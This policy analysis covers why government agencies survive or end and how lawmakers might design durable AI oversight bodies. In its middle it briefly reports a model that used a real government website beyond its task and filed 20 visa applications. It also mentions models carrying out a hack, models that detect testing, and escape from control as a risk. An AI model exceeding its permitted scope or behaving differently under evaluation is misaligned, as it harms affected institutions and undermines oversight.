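The eight agencies most closely tied to the crisis, which provided relief from poverty and unemployment, lasted 8.1 years on average, against 31.3 for the rest. Boin and colleagues attribute this to falling unemployment, which removed the reason for the relief agencies. The agencies that lasted include those that insure bank deposits, police the stock market and settle disputes between unions and employers, and their work did not end with the Depression. Eight is a small group, and the Second World War ended mass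 unemployment more completely than governments can usually end an emergency.

Of the bodies that ended, 83 percent did so under a Democratic president and Congress. This shows that an agency can end without its opponents winning an election. It doesn't show that Democrats turned against agencies they had created, because they held the presidency for the first twenty years of the period, when most of the endings occurred.

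### What legal protection can do

Members of Congress often try to protect a new agency from later presidents, for example by giving its leaders fixed terms or requiring that they come from both parties. Lewis tested whether such insulation lengthens an agency's life, using 423 agencies from his earlier data, and found that it did. Agencies created by law were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to survive fifty years than those created by executive action. Party-balance requirements and exemption from the normal White House budget review also helped. The evidence on fixed terms was weaker.

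Lewis's explanation is that presidents' views vary more than those of Congress. An agency that presidents find hard to redirect stays closer to what the typical member of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to abolish it. He assumed this link instead of measuring it because no measure of policy works across hundreds of agencies.

Being run by a commission did not by itself protect an agency. After Lewis controlled for other features, agencies with a single head were about three times as likely to last fifty years as those run by commissions. Commissions survived well only if their members also had fixed terms and a required balance of parties.

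The New Deal evidence is less encouraging for agency designers. Boin and colleagues found that independence from any larger department raised an agency's risk of termination for about the first five and a half years and lowered it afterwards. Having a board had much the same effect, with the change coming after six and a half years. Designers may therefore have to choose between protecting an agency in its early years and protecting it later.

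Most of the studies that tested end dates link them to shorter lives. Lewis found in both of his articles that agencies meant to be temporary ended sooner, and van Witteloostuijn and colleagues found that agencies with sunset clauses had roughly three times the risk of ending that other agencies had. Boin and colleagues found no significant effect among the New Deal bodies, but only eleven of those had such a clause. None of these studies can rule out that legislators put end dates on bodies they already doubted, which could also explain the shorter lives.

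Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues also looked at agencies that changed their official missions. Agencies that did so in the two years before Congress altered the relevant law were more likely to end, while those that did so afterwards were less likely to end. Few agencies changed their missions in any given year, so the estimates are rough. Agencies in trouble may also be quicker to look for a new mission, in which case the change would be a symptom of danger, not its cause. Still, the result counts against the idea that officials can save an agency by changing its mission before Congress acts.

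### The four expectations

Higgs's ratchet fits some of the cases, such as terrorism insurance and TSA's emergency power. It also loosely fits the statistics. Three-quarters of the New Deal bodies are gone, yet the survivors include some of the most important agencies in the US government. Lewis found that the total number of agencies grew steadily while more than half of the new ones ended.

But the ratchet is little help in predicting what will happen to any one body. It does not explain why the foreign investment committee gained powers while the stability council stopped using its own. The early closure of the Resolution Trust Corporation counts against the strong version, in which officials and their allies always find a reason to keep an agency going.

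Downs's theory that bureaus preserve themselves fits old agencies better than young ones, because an agency's risk of being closed rises at first and falls only later. The theory also assumes that officials fear for their jobs, and many have little reason to. Libgober traced federal employment records from 1974 to 2016 and found that closing an agency after a perceived failure usually had no detectable effect on whether its staff kept a federal job or on what they earned. The Renegotiation Board was one of the rare exceptions. His study concerns closures that followed accusations of failure, so its findings may not apply to other closures.

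The director of the pandemic accountability committee comes closest to the officials Downs described, since he or she has asked Congress for a broader name to match the committee's broader work. In most of the other cases, the pressure to expand came from outside. Members of Congress pushed the foreign investment committee into its larger role, and TSA got its cybersecurity work after criminals attacked a pipeline.

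Fading attention explains the pandemic office better than the other three theories do, but not perfectly. In Downs's cycle, interest fades gradually. The office had six people when a new president arrived and none five months later, which looks more like the result of a change of government than a loss of interest. The stability council's strongest power also fell out of use through specific decisions, including one judge's ruling and guidance from two Treasury Secretaries. The theory can't yet be tested on the AI institutes, because attention to AI has not faded.

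Outdated mandates are the hardest to find in the statistics, because an agency counts as a survivor even if its law no longer fits the danger. They are common in the cases. Until 2018 the foreign investment committee could not review a small stake in a technology company, however sensitive the technology. Two other gaps remain open. The stability council's designation power did not cover the banks that failed in 2023, and the American order on testing AI models defines dangerous models only by their hacking skill.

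The four accounts mostly explain different things. Higgs is right about the size of government, Downs is half right about age, Galvin and Hacker are right about wording, and the attention cycle describes some of the bodies that nobody outside government needs day to day.

### What seems to keep a body alive

The best-supported explanation for survival in these cases is that an agency does regular work that somebody outside government would miss within days. Passengers need screeners, foreign buyers want clearance, states want disaster money and property owners need terrorism cover. The bodies that provide these services have all either survived attempts to cut or end them or faced no serious attempt. The pandemic office and the chemical programme had no such users, and the chemical plants could do without the programme's inspections.

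An agency's survival depends on who would complain if its work stopped, so workload alone is the wrong measure of its chances. The Renegotiation Board had an enormous workload, but the people it dealt with every day wanted it abolished, and the taxpayers who benefited from it hardly knew it existed.

The statistics are consistent with this but do not prove it. Lewis estimated that a regulatory agency has a 48 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 25 percent for other agencies. Regulators deal regularly with organised groups, but those groups are often hostile, and Lewis had no direct measure of an agency's support. Carpenter and Lewis said that measuring support over time for every agency would have been very laborious, because there were more than 6,500 agency-years to cover.

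Regular work does more to help a body survive than to help it keep its influence. The American AI centre still tests new models, but it had little visible part in the decisions of June 2026.

A statute is a clearer case of partial protection. It makes an agency harder to abolish, as Lewis's figures and FEMA's survival in 2025 show, but a president can still decline to hire staff. The British institute's case suggests that an agency can do without a statute in the short run. Separate funding also gives partial protection, as the bank fees that pay for the stability council show.

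Changes of government matter in both the cases and the statistical studies, though not everywhere. The pandemic directorate closed, reopened and emptied under successive presidents, and the stability council's guidance changed under successive Treasury Secretaries. Britain's Labour government kept the AI institute set up under a Conservative prime minister and gave it more money. The American agencies that survived changes of party most easily were those with users in both parties, such as air travellers and hurricane-prone states.

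How well an agency performs seems to matter surprisingly little to its survival. Carpenter and Lewis's theory implies that agencies should end soon after visible failures, but they did not test that prediction, and the cases fit it poorly. TSA survived its failed tests of 2015, and Congress gave FEMA more powers after Hurricane Katrina, while the Renegotiation Board closed just after its results had improved.

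## Design choices for AI oversight bodies

The drafters of the law for an AI oversight body can decide how to word the body's task, where its money comes from, and what happens when the wording goes out of date. They can't control who wins the next election or which danger will worry ministers in ten years. Each drafting choice has a drawback, because a clause that protects the body from a hostile minister can also block a sensible correction.

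### Threat, technology or function

A mandate can be based on a danger, a technology or a job. The White House order of June 2026 is based on a danger, since only a model's skill at hacking can make it a "covered frontier model". The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is based on a technology and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

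The discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would have the American testing centre evaluate American and foreign systems, track progress, write standards and help people detect AI-generated content. Its list of duties includes some specific dangers, such as chemical and nuclear weapons, but the draft doesn't define the centre by any of them.

Computing power is easy to count, and developers know the figure before release, but it is an imperfect measure of danger because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then in two years a developer could match a model that just meets the FRONTIER Act's threshold today with a ninth of the operations, and fall outside the act. The bill lets a new under secretary in the Commerce Department raise the threshold,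 but not lower it.

The bill's list of "catastrophic" risks is much wider than the order's. It includes help with biological or cyber weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control. The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and it must come from a single incident, which the June draft did not require. Under the July text, a hundred thousand AI-assisted frauds of $20,000 each would not count, although the losses would total $2 billion.

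An oversight body defined by a task, such as investigating incidents, can start work before anyone has decided what kind of danger it faces. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. None went any further. A body limited to a list of weapons would not have covered the episode.

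In response, the White House told developers to disclose such incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would improve how the government tracks AI incidents. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a third attempt.

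The Department of Homeland Security set up a similar board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022, following an executive order. It dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating the Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. The board's mandate was flexible enough to cover almost any serious hack, but that did not protect its members from dismissal.

### The argument for a narrow mandate

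A small staff can become good at one subject, and Congress can agree on it. The American centre probably survived 2025 because both parties accepted its short list of security risks. Narrow work is also easier to check. Testers can see whether a model breaks into a test network, whereas an auditor under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and two honest auditors could easily disagree about that.

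Covering more dangers also costs more. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the American centre would need $26 million a year to run basic tests and set baseline standards, and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's 2025 AI plan. The larger figure includes work on international standards and foreign competition, so only part of the difference comes from covering more dangers. Even so, a centre with $15 million would cover most dangers badly if it tried to cover them all.

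Agreement on a danger can be short-lived. Washington's main worry about AI changed twice between the spring and September of 2026, but Congress moves much more slowly. The three laws that widened the foreign investment committee's powers came at intervals of 19 and 11 years. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

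Supporters of a broad mandate can therefore argue that a narrow body would be out of date for years at a time, and that each correction might have to wait for another disaster. But a broad mandate does not ensure that officials will act. The stability council could designate almost any large financial company and has designated none since 2014. A president can also stretch a vague mandate to cover other aims, as happened with "national security" in the US Steel case.

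Whether a narrow or a broad law is better depends on how fast the dangers change compared with how fast Congress can legislate. If they changed once in twenty years, a narrow law would be better, because Congress could keep up. For AI, the evidence favours a statute that sets out broad jobs, such as testing models and investigating incidents, with a short list of current priorities that officials can change. The office would still have a focus, and legislators would not have to predict the next danger.

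An emergency can produce a broad proposal. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out a hack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down any model it judged too dangerous, whatever the reason.

### What makes a mandate last

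A president can sign or replace an executive order quickly. The June order depends on available funds and states that it gives nobody a right to enforce it. Lewis's figures suggest that a statute would help a body survive, but legislators have to pass one first, and its definitions are hard to change afterward.

The European Commission created its AI Office by its own decision in January 2024. The EU's AI Act, which came into force that August, gave the Commission powers that the Office exercises. The Act covers hiring software and medical devices as well as the largest models, so no single emergency defines the Office's work. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

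Stix had outlined a separate European AI agency in 2021, an idea the European Parliament had supported twice. The EU's AI Act instead kept the AI Office inside the European Commission. Commissioners can therefore reorganise the Office or leave it short of staff, but they cannot drop the duties that the Act gives the Commission.

A second way to protect an oversight body is to fund it through fees. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers join a public register and pay a fee, but the fee could cover only the cost of running the register. Bank fees, by contrast, pay for the stability council's whole staff. A body funded by fees depends less on Congress's annual budget, but Congress has less control over it, and the companies that pay for it will expect some say in how it works.

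Fixed terms have become less useful in the United States. Jason Poulos, a congressional candidate in Massachusetts, proposed an AI commission whose members the president could dismiss only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct (Poulos, in *A Federal AI Authority*). If courts rejected that protection, the commission would rely on its own funding, binding standards and a parallel tier of state regulators. That fallback may be needed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings, including one on the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Lewis measured the effect of fixed terms in an earlier legal era, so his results may overstate their effect now.

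Duties that outsiders can enforce matter most when a government would prefer an oversight body to be inactive. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years, and lets people sue if it misses the deadline. The agency set a standard for airborne particles in 1987 and was late with the next review. The American Lung Association sued, and in 1994 a federal judge ordered the agency to finish. The agency issued its first standard for fine particles in 1997. A drawback of such suits is that they can determine which work officials do first, regardless of what the staff think is urgent.

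The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue developers that break its transparency rules. But if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would pause. A federal administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore file a weak case to stall the state's.

Publication duties take comparatively few resources. The American centre could stop publishing reports on leading American models because no law required it to publish them. The FRONTIER Act puts most of the duty to publish on developers, who would have to post their safety plans, a report on each new model, and a redacted copy of a yearly audit. Those documents would keep appearing even if officials were told to say nothing.

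Published rules help people who want to get around them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models governments that use AI for their own decisions. In this model, stable review procedures make blatant abuse easier to catch, but a later government can study them and learn what will pass. The setting differs from AI oversight, but a company could study a published test in the same way. This is a reason to keep some test questions secret, as Scale does with its chemistry questions, while publishing the results.

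### Does protection also preserve bad mandates?

If Congress had copied the June order's definition into a statute and had a commission apply it, with its own funding and commissioners who were hard to dismiss, the commission might last fifty years and spend most of them testing only for hacking. If Lewis is right that protected agencies last partly because presidents struggle to redirect them, a president would also struggle to correct the commission's mistake.

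Drafters can reduce this risk by making a body's funding, duty to publish and power to see models hard to change, while keeping its list of dangers easy to change. But an official who can add a danger to the list can usually remove one too, which is why the stability council's guidance moved back and forth with each new Treasury Secretary.

One option is to let officials add a danger to the oversight body's list quickly but require them to publish evidence and wait for comments before they remove one. Over time the list would grow too long, much as airport security rules did. That is probably a smaller problem than an empty list, as long as the body can still decide which dangers get most of its time.

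### Planning to change

In 2010 Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen used the term "planned adaptation" for regulation in which the regulator commits in advance to revise its rules as knowledge improves, and takes steps to produce that knowledge. They found few American programmes that did both. The best-known example is the air quality standards, which are reviewed every five years using research on the health effects of pollution.

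Drafters have four main tools for this. They work differently when everybody is busy with something else.

| Tool | What happens if nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | The mandate continues unchanged | Officials can miss the date or write an empty review |
| Sunset clause | The mandate ends | Useful work can lapse by accident |
| List that officials can update | The list stays as it is | Officials can shorten it as well as lengthen it |
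| Trigger tied to measured abilities | A review starts once models pass a set score | It reacts only to abilities that somebody measures |

*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) treats sunset and review clauses together, as automatic prompts that stop obsolete rules from surviving through inertia. But if nobody acts, a programme ends under a sunset clause and continues under a review clause, so only a sunset clause could have ended the chemical security programme by accident.

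The EU AI Act adapts mostly through reviews and lists. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028 it must evaluate the AI Office, including whether the Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 it must report on the whole Act. The Commission can add a high-risk use without a new law, but only within areas the Act already names, such as employment or policing. It can also raise or lower the computing threshold for the largest models, and it can subject a model below the threshold to the same rules.

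The system has not yet had a real test. In 2028 the Commission would be judging its own department, the AI Office, and it may not want to report that the Office is failing. Scheduled reviews also do not stop politicians from changing a law at other times. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, which had not yet taken effect.

Reviews on fixed dates may also be too infrequent for AI. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone keeps doubling every five months, roughly the pace the British institute measured, it will grow about 28-fold between reviews two years apart. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) therefore recommends linking reviews to risk and capability thresholds. For example, a law could require a new review whenever task length had grown eightfold since the last one, which would happen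 every 15 months at the same pace.

Such a trigger needs a reliable measurement, which is hard to get from models that suspect they are being tested. The measurement also has to be visible to outsiders. In *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the law firm Cooley interprets the order's instruction to "develop and maintain" its tests as a way to keep up with the technology. But the tests are classified, unlike the EU's criteria, so no outsider could tell if American officials let them become outdated.

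### One office in three futures

Suppose it is 2031 and the United States has turned the June order into a small permanent office with $15 million a year and 40 staff, most of them security specialists. Its threshold is a score on a classified hacking test. Developers submit models voluntarily, and the office can look at each one for up to 30 days. Like the order, the office has no review date or end date.

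In one possible future, the threat has receded because AI tools find and repair software flaws before attackers can use them. The office never raised its threshold, because any official who did so would be blamed for the next attack. Six models crossed it in 2027 and sixty in 2031. If two people spend a month on each model, the work has grown from one full-time post to ten. The office looks busier, and its director cites this growth to ask for more money.

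An ordinary review clause might not show whether an AI testing office's work is still needed, because the staff would count the models they had tested. A better clause would require reviewers to look at something outside the office, such as how many successful attacks used AI. It would also help to set an end date for the testing duty, not just for the office, because supporters would then have to explain why the testing should continue.

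In another future, hacking is still a problem, but a worse one has appeared. A developer has trained a model that scores below the threshold and can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The developer asks whether the model is covered, and it is not. The office has no biologists, and testing for biological weapons is not its job.

If an executive order set the definition, the president could correct it in a day. Correcting the same wording in a statute would take an act of Congress, so here the order's weaker legal basis is an advantage. A statute could be as flexible if it let officials update a list of covered dangers, but the office would also need a few people to look for dangers not yet on the list. An end date would help little unless it happened to fall in the right year.

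In the third future, nothing dramatic has happened for four years. Congress has cut the budget to $6 million, and the best specialists have gone to AI companies. Developers have stopped submitting models because nothing requires them to. Nobody has updated the test since 2028. The office still has a website and the test is secret, so almost nobody knows that the test no longer works.

A sunset clause would end this office. The most useful clause would require it to publish a page of facts each year, such as how many models it tested, how many staff it had and when it last updated the test. These facts wouldn't help a hacker. If outsiders could sue over a missing report, its absence would at least make the news. Compulsory submission of models would do more, because the office would then have work whether or not anyone was worried, but the June order expressly rules out the kind of compulsory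 approval that would bring in every model.

### Money and location

IFP's funding plan would suit the first two futures better than the third. IFP proposes higher annual funding from Congress, spare money from NIST's laboratories, a Commerce Department reserve fund, and a NIST foundation that could take gifts from industry and philanthropists. Officials or donors can cut off any of these sources. IFP also assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, which looks optimistic when models improve this quickly.

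A smaller, more immediate choice is how much to give the American centre in 2027. The administration asked for $27 million, which is close to IFP's minimum, while the House science committee's bill would allow $20 million. Neither sum would close the gap with the British institute, which has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer.

An oversight body's location within government matters mainly once attention fades. The Commerce Department promotes companies and may neglect an office that annoys them. The kill switch bill would put its powers in the Homeland Security Department, which might treat AI mainly as a security problem, as it did with disasters after 2001. The Pentagon's role in designing incident reports carries a similar risk.

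The FRONTIER Act keeps the work in the Commerce Department but moves some of it out of the testing centre. In the June draft, the centre's director would have overseen the auditors. The July bill gives that job to the new under secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. The centre would then have to persuade one more official to read its results. But an under secretary has more standing in Washington than the head of an office inside NIST, which might have helped in June 2026.

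### Who should choose the auditors?

The FRONTIER Act's main proposal is to license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to examine the largest developers at least every six months. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an audit. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

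An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would create a market for independent checking, much as inspectors and insurers grew up around other industries. Auditors would then earn their living from the mandate, and they would oppose its repeal just as strongly whether or not the audits were still useful. Higgs's iron triangle begins this way.

In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, industry opponents said the June draft contained an "aggressive auditing regime". Other critics think the plan is too soft. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer hires its own auditor. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a conflict of interest, since an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. Tech Policy Press similarly warned that many assessors are small and easily become dependent on the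 companies they assess.

The bill has some protection against this. Auditors must show that they are independent of the industry, and they lose their licence if models they approved turn out to be unsafe, unless they had reported the problem. But revoking a licence after a disaster does little to prevent the first one.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and assign them to companies, which would pay into a common fund. This would remove auditors' reason to please the companies they audit. Anthropic has also called for licensed evaluators and pooled funding, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The weak point in the Federation's plan is that the fees would be voluntary, so a company could stop paying when the findings became awkward.

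The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers stand to lose their own money if they misjudge the danger. That works well for losses that happen often enough to price. But insurers might exclude AI disasters, as they excluded terrorism after September 11, and the government would then have to judge the risk again.

The table puts the main proposals, and the EU law, through the same three futures.

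| Proposal | The threat recedes | A different danger appears | Attention fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Officials can raise the thresholds and free some companies | Covered if it is on the list and strikes in one large incident | Developers must still publish, and states can sue |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can remove uses from the high-risk list | The Commission can add uses within existing areas | Duties stay in law, but the Office may lack staff |
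| Audit clearinghouse | Auditors have a reason to keep the work going | New accreditation standards can include it | Companies can stop paying |
| Compulsory insurance | Premiums should fall | Insurers may exclude it | Companies still need cover |

The FRONTIER Act does best in the last column, except for its strongest requirement. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year after the under secretary first licenses one that can take on the work. If the under secretary never issued a licence, the duty would never start. The bill's other yearly audit, which checks only whether a company follows its own safety plan, begins on a fixed date. Giving the licensed audits a fixed start date too, and having a government team do them if no private auditor had qualified by then, would close the gap.
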